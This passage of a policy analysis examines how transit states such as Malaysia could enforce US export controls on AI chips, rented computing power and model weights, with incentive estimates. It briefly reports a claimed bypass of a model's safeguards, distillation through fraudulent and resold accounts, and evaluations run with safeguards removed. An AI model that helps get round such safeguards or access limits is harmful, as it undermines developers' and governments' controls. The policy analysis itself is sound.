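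China's foreign ministry has complained that the United States is interfering in China's "normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint has some force for rented computing power, because section 744.24 covers commercial customers as well as military ones. The United States replies that a civilian company may share its models with the army, and that a data centre cannot tell in advance which companies will do so. That is a reason for caution about large customers, but the same argument would justify restricting almost any company in China.

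### Privacy and sovereignty

Most data-centre operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says this is one reason the trade ministry lacks customer data. He wants a secure reporting system that identifies affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets. Customers have reason to worry about the American system, because the data centre may have to disclose who they are and who owns them to a server supplier that also deals with their competitors.

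Commercial contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a Malaysian statute could let operators report to a Malaysian regulator without breaching confidentiality. The regulator could then certify to the supplier that it had checked the customers, without disclosing their names. This would work only if BIS accepted such certificates, but it has so far asked for enough information to verify compliance.

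A more serious privacy problem arises if the state wants to know what customers compute. Names, owners, chip numbers and rental periods are ordinary business records that a regulator can collect without looking at anyone's data. But those records cannot show whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a chatbot. To decide whether the American exclusion applies, an operator would have to inspect the customer's work or take the customer's word. For most rentals, it seems better to rely on a signed declaration and investigate specific warning signs, because routine inspection would expose every honest customer's confidential work.

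The sovereignty objection to American re-export rules also applies to controls on a service that a Malaysian company provides in Malaysia. The usual reply is that buyers of American technology accept its conditions. That is fair for future purchases, where the seller has to give notice of them, but much weaker for operators who bought chips when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. The exemption for data centres on American soil strengthens the objection, since Malaysia loses a type of business that the United States still allows at home. An American official could reply that US investigators can get records more easily from a provider in Virginia, but Malaysia could offer similar access through its own regulator.

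Malaysia could answer much of the sovereignty objection by applying its own rules to every large customer, whatever its nationality. American and Chinese developers would then face the same registration, customer checks and reporting, and the government would cut off a user on evidence about its conduct. The United States would probably find such a law insufficient, because a Chinese company with a lawful commercial project could still rent as many chips as it wanted unless BIS refused the licence.

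## Controlling model weights and access to models

A Chinese developer that has trained a model on rented chips in Johor can send the weights to China in under an hour. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 37 minutes.

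A foreign government might ask a transit state to stop four things: people forwarding copies of weights stored in the country, weights passing through its networks without being stored there, companies reselling access to models hosted elsewhere, and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

| Request | What the state could see | What it could lawfully order | Is it realistic? |
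|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a stored copy from leaving | The host and perhaps its customer; the file only with help | With a suitable law, that the host lock, preserve or delete the file | Yes, if someone identifies the copy in time |
| Stop weights crossing its networks | Addresses, timing and volume of mostly encrypted traffic | That a network company block an address | Rarely |
| Stop resale of access | Local companies and their payments, but not what their customers ask the model | Fraud charges now; licences for resellers under a new law | Partly, since resellers can move |
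| Stop distillation | Almost nothing | Little beyond charges for fraud in opening accounts | No, except by helping the developer |

### Stored copies and passing traffic

A government has the most control over a copy of the weights stored on its territory, because a court can give orders to whoever runs the data centre. But it still needs someone, most likely the developer whose weights have gone missing, to identify the file. Weights look like any other large block of data, and a company that rents out rack space cannot look inside its customers' servers.

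If someone stole the model weights, ordinary laws against computer intrusion may let the police seize the server. If a customer lawfully holds a copy and sends it to Shanghai, there is no theft, and Malaysia would need an export rule that covers the file. This is because its July 2025 directive covers only hardware, and its catch-all control requires a link to weapons of mass destruction.

Operators can make theft over a network much slower by limiting how much data a server sends out each day. A server that runs a model has to send out short answers, but it almost never has to send out the whole file of weights. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would allow about three million answers of 500 words, while a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 280 days to leave. A transit state could require such limits at the few sites that hold restricted weights. The limits would not stop an employee from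 walking out with a drive, so the sites would also need guards and control over who handles the disks.

Weights that only pass through a country are much harder to stop. Suppose someone sends them from Jakarta to Shanghai over a cable that passes through Singapore. The Singapore network company sees two addresses and a few terabytes of encrypted data, which could equally be a company's nightly backup. The government could order the company to block one of the addresses, but the sender would probably find another route. This is also why the law on cyber operations requires little of states that data only cross. Inspecting the contents would mean breaking the encryption that banks and hospitals rely on. A duty for this case does not seem worth writing.

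### Why laws on intangible transfers need an exporter

Export laws have long covered more than physical goods. Malaysia and Singapore, like the EU, treat sending listed technology abroad electronically as an export. For example, before an engineering company in Penang emails drawings of a controlled machine tool to a foreign customer, it looks up the drawings on the control list, checks the customer and applies for a permit. No customs officer sees the email, so the company keeps a record, which the regulator audits afterwards. This works because the company is established, knows what it is sending and wants to stay in business.

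It may be unclear who is exporting model weights. One company may own the data centre in Johor, a second may run the cloud service, and a third may have trained the model. If Malaysia treated the cloud customer as the exporter, as BIS has done, an engineer in Shanghai might need a Malaysian permit to download a file to his own computer. Cloud software can also copy files between countries for backup without anyone deciding to export them, and a permit requirement would not stop someone from stealing weights.

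A transit state could place the duty on the host instead. A data centre or cloud company that knows, or has good reason to suspect, that it holds restricted weights could not release them abroad without a permit. The state can identify the host and revoke its licence. The host would not have to search its customers' files, but it could not ignore a credible warning from a developer.

The law would also have to name model weights explicitly. American law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that when the United States restricted two models in June 2026, it did not identify any item for which they were required. A general-purpose model fits the definition badly because it may not be essential to any item on the control list, even though it helps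 with almost everything. The United States had avoided this problem in 2025 by giving weights their own category.

### The American control on closed weights

BIS announced that category, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, on 13 January 2025 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*. An ECCN identifies an entry on the American control list. The category was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and covered the unpublished weights of "closed" models if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

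That was a high threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

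Exports of model weights above the threshold needed a licence for every country unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that BIS would normally refuse licences for all but 18 allied destinations. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could hold the weights elsewhere without a licence, though not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An American company could therefore have kept its weights in its own data centre in Johor, under security conditions, while a Malaysian company would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

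The control also had a foreign direct product rule, which covered weights that anyone trained abroad on controlled chips. If a Chinese company had trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Johor, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to China.

Published weights were exempt, and closed models were too if they were trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, so the threshold could rise without a BIS decision. A Chinese developer could have freed some American weights from control by publishing a model that took more computing power to train than any already published. Closed models built on published ones were also exempt if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

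The control on model weights appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts treat the May announcement as the repeal. BIS formalised the rescission on 19 November 2026, as its notice on remote access to advanced semiconductors confirms. Holland & Knight list the weights category and its foreign direct product rule among the deletions.

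The remaining American rules deal with weights indirectly. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned foreign companies against training models for Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies that did so could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, exporters must verify limits on remote users' transfer of weights, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

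These rules, like the November 2026 rule on remote access, depend on the chips or the parties involved. Without ECCN 4E091, the American control list has no entry for frontier weights themselves, so a transit state that wanted to align its list with the American one would have no such entry to copy.

### The June 2026 letter on Mythos and Fable

For 18 days in the summer of 2026, the United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through a letter to the company. Anthropic received the letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both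 models for everyone. The letter had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes.

The Commerce Department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

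The letter also treated use of a model over a network as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite position in its published opinions on cloud services. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could instead have treated the model's answers as exports, since a user plainly receives each one. That argument is difficult to make because the letter named the models but did not specify which controlled items their answers would contain. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

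The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Press reports that Mayer Brown cites describe a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge its decision.

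On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

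Because Anthropic controlled access to the running models, the letter cut off every Fable user in Malaysia without any action by a Malaysian official. The letter would not have affected a copy of the weights already in Shanghai. An exporting state therefore hardly needs a transit state's help to cut off access to a hosted model, but it does need that help when someone has placed a copy of the weights in the transit state, lawfully or unlawfully.

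Control through the developer also creates a diplomatic problem. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who study cyber security at the University of Surrey. A government that lost access in June would have reason to ask for some assurance of supply before agreeing to guard American weights.

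### Resold access and distillation, as developers describe them

Developers also refuse customers on their own initiative. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Since September 2025, its terms have excluded companies more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not sell access, wherever they operate. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary discloses its owner, Anthropic turns it away, so Singapore has nothing to enforce.

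Most of what the public knows about evasion of these rules comes from Anthropic itself. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The developers allegedly used commercial proxy services that resell access to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

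The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A single account would therefore not look suspicious, and only someone who can compare thousands of them will notice the pattern. Anthropic can do that with its records of requests, network addresses and shared infrastructure, but the Malaysian government cannot.

Outsiders cannot check these claims, because Anthropic holds the logs. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the company has a commercial interest in the matter and has consistently supported export restrictions. However, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic made a larger claim in September 2026, accusing seven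 Chinese developers and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. Some of the developers allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which they could have done without accounts of their own.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This estimate is only as reliable as Anthropic's ability to detect the harvesting that continues. Even a 99% cut to the 16 million exchanges reported in February would leave 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

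All this is weak evidence about transit countries. The reports by The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine place the developers in China but do not say where the proxy services were based. They do not establish resale through Southeast Asia, though it is plausible because American companies sell there freely.

A transit state that found a reseller could charge it with fraud if it had used stolen cards or invented identities, as Singapore's prosecutors have done in relation to servers. But a reseller that opened accounts in its own name and let Chinese customers use them may only have broken its contract. The state could require resellers to hold a licence and record who their customers are, but a proxy service could soon reopen in another country because it needs little more than an ordinary server and a way to take payments. The state would probably achieve more by acting on developers'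 reports, since a developer knows which accounts belong together and the police can find out who paid for them.

Police would find it even harder to act against distillation itself. The violations Anthropic describes are of its terms of service and regional restrictions, though The Hacker News calls distillation illegal for competitors. In the United States, text written by a machine without a human author has no copyright. Distillation is also a standard way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges. A Chinese developer could add that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Malaysian lawmakers would have to settle that argument before banning training on another model's answers, and anyone enforcing the ban would then have to prove where the training data came from.

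### Openly published weights

Once a developer publishes its weights, a buyer in Shanghai can download them, so stopping copies in a transit state achieves nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers and programmers spread the methods through papers and free software, and the United States had lifted most of the controls by 2000.

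Models with published weights are still less capable than the best closed ones, at least at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 from July 2026. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Closed weights are therefore still worth guarding, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

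A duty on transit states could still help in some cases. For example, if someone steals closed weights and posts them online from a server in Singapore, a takedown within hours might come before many people have copied them. A takedown would be pointless after a few thousand downloads, so the developer would need to be able to reach an official there at any hour.

Someone might also retrain a published model to design pathogens and keep the new weights private. The retrained model would be closed, and a host that knew what it was could refuse to pass it on. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping non-State actors in this way. The American control of 2025 would not have covered the retrained model, because this retraining takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

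The last situation is running a large published model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and the model needs further working memory to answer queries. Users without that hardware have to rent it, so they go through the same customer checks as anyone else making a large rental from the data centre. Smaller published models run on a desktop computer, so their users can avoid these checks.

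Transit states have a reason to resist anything broader. If the US government withdraws a hosted model again, they could partly replace it with published weights, which anyone can run on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published weights to smaller countries for this purpose, but add that this fallback depends partly on China, which could restrict its developers' future releases.

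## Giving transit countries reasons to comply

A transit country can pass a good law and train inspectors but still not enforce the law. Whether it carries out its duties depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose by doing so. Diversion brings it some income. Stopping diversion costs money and may anger China, and most of the benefit goes to the United States.

### The transit state's reckoning

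If it considers only money, a transit state gains from enforcement when

(p₀ − p₁) × S + A > T + E + R

Here S is what the country would lose in a year if the exporting state punished it, for example by withholding chips or taxing its goods. The probability of punishment is p₀ if the country tolerates diversion and p₁ if it enforces. A is any aid the country receives for enforcing. T is the income from the trade that enforcement would end, E is the cost of enforcement, and R is the expected cost of Chinese retaliation.

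A threat gives a transit country a reason to comply only to the extent that the country's own conduct changes the chance that the exporting state will carry it out. If the United States would withhold the chips whether or not the country complies, p₀ equals p₁, and the threat gives the government no reason to act, however large S is.

Malaysia offers enough figures for a rough illustration, although several of the inputs below are assumptions.

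**Punishment.** USTR's proposed tariff on Malaysian goods could rise from 18% to 25%. The United States imported about $52.5 billion of Malaysian goods in 2024. If the tariff applied to half of that, the extra seven percentage points would come to about $1.8 billion a year. Importers would pay the tariff, but Malaysian sellers would probably bear much of it through lower prices and lost orders. Suppose the United States also refused licences for $5 billion of AI hardware a year, about three times Megaspeed's average annual imports, based on the total in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. If each dollar of that hardware would have brought Malaysia 15 cents in wages, rent, electricity payments and tax, Malaysia would lose about another $750 million a year, bringing S to about $2.6 billion.

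**Income.** China's recorded server imports from Malaysia averaged $1.9 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If all of these servers were diverted and Malaysian dealers kept 10%, smuggling earned the country $190 million a year. Megaspeed's internal records cover $13.3 billion of deals over the same two years. If the whole sum was rent that Chinese customers paid in Malaysia, and 15% stayed in the country, rentals earned it about $1 billion a year. This rental estimate is deliberately high, because the records include deposits and loans, and operators could rent some of the capacity to other customers.

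**Enforcement.** The table allows $50 million a year, a ninth of what the Trump administration requested for the whole of BIS.

**Retaliation.** China buys roughly $40 billion of Malaysian goods a year. If it cut those purchases by 5% and Malaysia lost 30 cents of income on each dollar of lost sales, the total loss would be $600 million. Beijing has little reason to defend smugglers in public, so the chance of retaliation in the table is 10% if Malaysia stops only smuggled servers and 30% if it also cuts off Chinese tenants.

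| $ million a year | Stop smuggled servers | Stop smuggled servers and rentals to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Income given up (T) | 190 | 1,190 |
| Enforcement (E) | 50 | 50 |
| Expected retaliation (R) | 60 | 180 |
| Total cost | 300 | 1,420 |
| Loss if punished (S) | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Fall in the chance of punishment needed to break even without aid | 12 percentage points | 55 percentage points |

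On these numbers, Malaysia should stop smuggling if doing so would cut the chance of punishment by 12 percentage points, say from 30% to 18%. To justify ending the rentals as well, enforcement would have to cut it by 55 points, and few governments would believe that their behaviour has so much influence on American trade policy. Doubling the cost of enforcement would add only two points to either threshold. Rental income has a much larger effect, and if only 5% of it stayed in Malaysia, the 55-point threshold would fall to 29.

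Retaliation is the hardest term to estimate. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, the number of Chinese visitors fell from about eight million in 2016 to about four million in 2017. Australia lost Chinese sales of barley, wine and coal in 2020, but many of its exporters found other buyers. If Malaysia were certain of losing the $600 million, ending the rentals would require a fall of about 71 points.

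The American rule on remote access changes Malaysia's incentives, because Malaysian data centres now need an American licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. If the operators obey, Malaysia loses the income from those rentals whatever its own government does, and it loses little more by telling them to comply. This may partly explain why the trade minister told them to comply two days after BIS released the rule.

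National totals also don't show how gains and losses are divided within a country. A few brokers and data-centre groups earn the income from diversion, while a higher tariff would fall on makers of furniture or rubber gloves who have no part in it. A minister may also refuse a profitable bargain because it looks like taking orders from Washington, an accusation critics made against Malaysia's trade agreement in 2025.

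### American pressure since November 2026

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is the main American measure aimed at countries. In the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to all five. A data-centre company from any of these countries now needs a licence even if all its customers are local banks.

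BIS reviews each application separately. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS considers the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and its coordination with BIS on enforcement. The last two criteria link a government's conduct to its companies' chip supply, so they widen the gap between p₀ and p₁. BIS can therefore refuse an honest Malaysian operator because of poor enforcement by Malaysian customs, which gives the operator a reason to press its government to improve. The incentive would be stronger if BIS announced how much weight it gives these criteria and what a country must do to leave the list.

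Under the five-country rule, a supplier needs no licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, though it must send BIS monthly reports of who received what, where and when. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. One practical argument for the exemption is that American courts have jurisdiction over an American parent. But the exemption also means that Malaysia would lose less if it were refused chips, and that the loss would fall on local owners, who are best placed to complain that the rule protects American business.

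The rule also puts pressure on countries outside the five. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary can add others to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. In the rule's opening summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion". The department will consider new licence requirements, a lower status for such countries in the American export-control system, and import restrictions, a possibility The Vanguard USA (2026) also reported. It may also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

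This is a warning about what officials will consider, and the summary does not define toleration. BIS would also need another legal basis for import restrictions, because its statute concerns exports. The most likely basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. A government reading the warning might reasonably think such restrictions much less likely than a refused licence.

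On 23 November, a week after the rule came out, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with its parent company Swiftdata, several subsidiaries and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. BIS will probably refuse licences to supply them, and The Straits Times notes that they may have trouble getting even spare parts. The listing is a warning to other firms, but it does little harm to the Malaysian government and does not remove the chips already in Malaysian data centres.

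Nvidia went further than the rule requires and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which first appeared in the Financial Times. The report's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project in which Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, was to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. One executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

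Nvidia could lose a lot of revenue from a long halt. It booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although this overstates Southeast Asia's purchases because it includes some sales in Taiwan and China. The four governments can see from the halt how quickly the supply can stop. But the halt does little to reward enforcement, because it applies equally to countries that seize smuggled servers and countries that ignore them. In the inequality, it raises p₀ and p₁ together.

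The United Arab Emirates has fared much better. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule called "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Under the November rule, licence applications for the country have a presumption of approval, meaning BIS expects to grant them. Transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities need no licence, according to Holland & Knight.

The UAE earned this even though Dubai had been a main route for A.Q. Khan's nuclear network and for goods bound for Iran. But its largest AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE promised in 2025 to align its rules with American ones, and it has also promised to invest heavily in the United States. Malaysian officials could conclude that they would gain more from negotiating a good deal with the United States than from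 improving customs enforcement, and American officials have not published an assessment that would show otherwise.

### How earlier pressure on transit countries turned out

The UAE adopted its first general export-control law under a very similar threat. In February 2007 BIS proposed a new group of countries, "destinations of diversion concern", that would face extra licence requirements. The UAE was the obvious first candidate because of its trade with Iran. It enacted a law that August, and BIS never created the group. However, the UAE took about two more years to set up the committee to run the system, and Dubai's trade with Iran continued to thrive. Officials became noticeably stricter in 2010, when new UN and American sanctions put the emirate's banks at risk.

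Malaysia officially attributes its Strategic Trade Act to Resolution 1540, but that resolution was six years old when the lower house approved the bill in April 2010. American officials had wanted such a law since investigators found the Khan network's centrifuge parts, and the vote came about a week before Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, met Barack Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. It is hard to think of a reason for the hurry other than American pressure, though the timing does not prove that pressure caused the vote. The law did produce a working permit system.

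In July 2010 the US Congress enacted the idea behind the 2007 proposal in a sanctions act on Iran. The act required the president to designate a country as a "destination of diversion concern" if its government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. Exports of those goods to the country would then need a licence, which officials would refuse by default. The president could delay the controls for a year, and then extend the delay, if the government was strengthening its export controls and cooperating against diversion. This rewards improvement better than the November rule does, because a country can avoid the penalty altogether by acting in time.

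No president appears to have designated any country under the provision. The UAE's conduct became stricter in 2010, and supporters of the provision could say that the threat of designation was enough, but the change could be explained equally well by the same act's threat that foreign banks would lose their American accounts if they did certain business with Iran. A sceptic could add that presidents disliked punishing a military partner and that other governments soon noticed this.

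The European Union faced a comparable problem after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when European exports to Kyrgyzstan and other countries near Russia rose steeply. The EU first sent a sanctions envoy to transit countries and drew up a short list of the goods most useful on the battlefield. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023, and Kazakhstan introduced electronic tracking of cargo that April. In June 2023 the EU adopted an anti-circumvention tool that lets it ban exports of particular goods to a third country that presents a continuing and especially high risk of re-export to Russia. The European Commission first proposed using the tool in February 2026, reportedly against Kyrgyzstan, for computer-controlled machine tools and radios. The proposal is too recent to judge by trade figures.

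Three years of persuasion had mixed results. Several countries acted against goods on the short list, but Russia found other suppliers, mainly through China and Hong Kong. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only about a tenth lower than before the invasion. Threatening banks worked faster. In December 2023 the United States warned foreign banks that they could lose access to its financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 because Turkish banks began refusing payments, including some for lawful goods.

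The closest existing model for pressure by many countries at once is the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets standards against money laundering. A grey-listed country has agreed to fix weaknesses in its controls while the FATF monitors it. Banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier, even though the list itself carries no penalty.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to measure that effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after listing. That would be over $30 billion for an economy the size of Malaysia's. The full amount would not belong in S, because the income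 a country loses in a year from a fall in investment and lending is much smaller than the fall itself.

Not everyone accepts that the effect is so large. Countries often enter the list when their economies or governments are already in trouble, and no statistical method can fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of those troubles. Earlier research on blacklists of offshore financial centres found little effect on bank flows. The UAE was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet it attracted record foreign direct investment of about $30 billion in 2023. A rich trading hub can evidently withstand a listing that would hurt a poorer country, which weakens the case for using a similar list against Singapore.

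Evidence about laws is more encouraging. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Critics say that governments can copy a model law without convicting anyone, and that cautious banks cut off charities and migrants sending money home. They also object that a small group writes the standards for everyone.

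Even so, the grey list has two advantages over American pressure on chips. China, Malaysia and Singapore are all FATF members, so Malaysia can meet the standard without taking sides between Washington and Beijing. A listed country also receives a written plan of what it must do to get off the list. The chip trade already sees private reactions like that of the banks, as Nvidia and Aolani's lenders showed in November, but governments cannot easily reverse them without a comparable plan.

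### Laws on paper and the next hub

History suggests that pressuring countries leads them to pass laws more reliably than to enforce them. Malaysia's chip directive of July 2025 came one week after Donald Trump wrote to the Malaysian government threatening a 25% tariff. The ministry's announcement went further than the directive itself, so if it satisfied American officials, they rewarded Malaysia for requirements that the directive did not contain.

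A weak law may still be a useful start. When customs officers seized servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026, they were able to cite a missing permit. To get more than a statute, the exporting state would have to tie its rewards to permit decisions, inspections and prosecutions. Enforcement is harder to assess than whether a law exists, since a country that reports no seizures may have no smuggling or may not have looked for it.

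A second difficulty is that the trade can move to another country, as one Chinese tenant did on paper from Singapore to Malaysia. The November rule could cause this on a larger scale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that projects outside the restricted countries and the five new ones, for example in Europe, can keep buying American hardware for ordinary customers. The new review policy also favours some of the countries the trade could move to. According to A&O Shearman, countries in two older control groups, one of which includes Saudi Arabia, get a presumption of approval, while Singapore gets only case-by-case review.

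Malaysia would then give up its income without reducing diversion. BIS has partly addressed this by restricting five countries at once, keeping the power to add more, and applying its rule on rented computing power worldwide. A broker can send the next crate through a different airport within weeks, but a data centre needs a building, a large electricity supply and cooling, which take a year or more to arrange elsewhere. Pressure on a few countries should therefore limit rentals for longer than it limits server smuggling. Because data centres are hard to move, the rentals are also valuable to the host country, so its government will resist pressure on them most.

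### Licensed sales to China

American policy towards China itself gives transit states their best argument. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

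The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. The exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. A 25% American tariff took effect on the same day. It would presumably apply when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*.

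The volume cap allows a great deal of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 500,000 of them would equal about three-quarters of Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025.

The easier policy applies to exports from the United States, but the January rule kept a presumption of denial for re-exports to China and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. The rules for an H200 therefore depend heavily on who sells it and where it goes.

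| Buyer | American treatment of an H200 |
|---|---|
| American cloud company, for its own site in Johor | No licence under the five-country rule, but monthly reports |
| Malaysian data-centre company in Johor | Licence, reviewed case by case |
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | Presumption of approval, or no licence between preapproved entities |
| Chinese company in Shanghai, supplied from the United States | Case-by-case review if the January conditions are met |
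| The same company, supplied by a reseller in Johor | Presumption of denial |
| The same company's subsidiary in Johor | Presumption of denial under the January rule |

The last row may have changed. Katten describe the easier review as covering lower-performance chips destined for China or Macau, but A&O Shearman write that after the November rule it also covers entities headquartered there.

To Malaysia's government, the arrangement can look like an attempt to move a profitable trade to the United States. Malaysia must keep an H200 from a buyer to whom Nvidia may sell the same model directly, while the US government collects a tariff. China can make the same point when it calls the controls economic coercion, since a chip that is safe enough to sell directly to a company in Shanghai is hardly more dangerous if it arrives through Johor.

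American officials can reply that a licensed sale lets them choose the chip, limit the volume, check the customer and exclude military users, while a smuggled one does not. The policy also keeps the more powerful Blackwell chips restricted. A B200 is far above the limit of 21,000 TPP, so smuggling a rack of them to Shanghai through Malaysia still defeats the control. This reply is persuasive for Blackwell chips but weak for H200s. The United States could defend its request more easily if it asked transit states to concentrate on the chips it refuses to sell to China.

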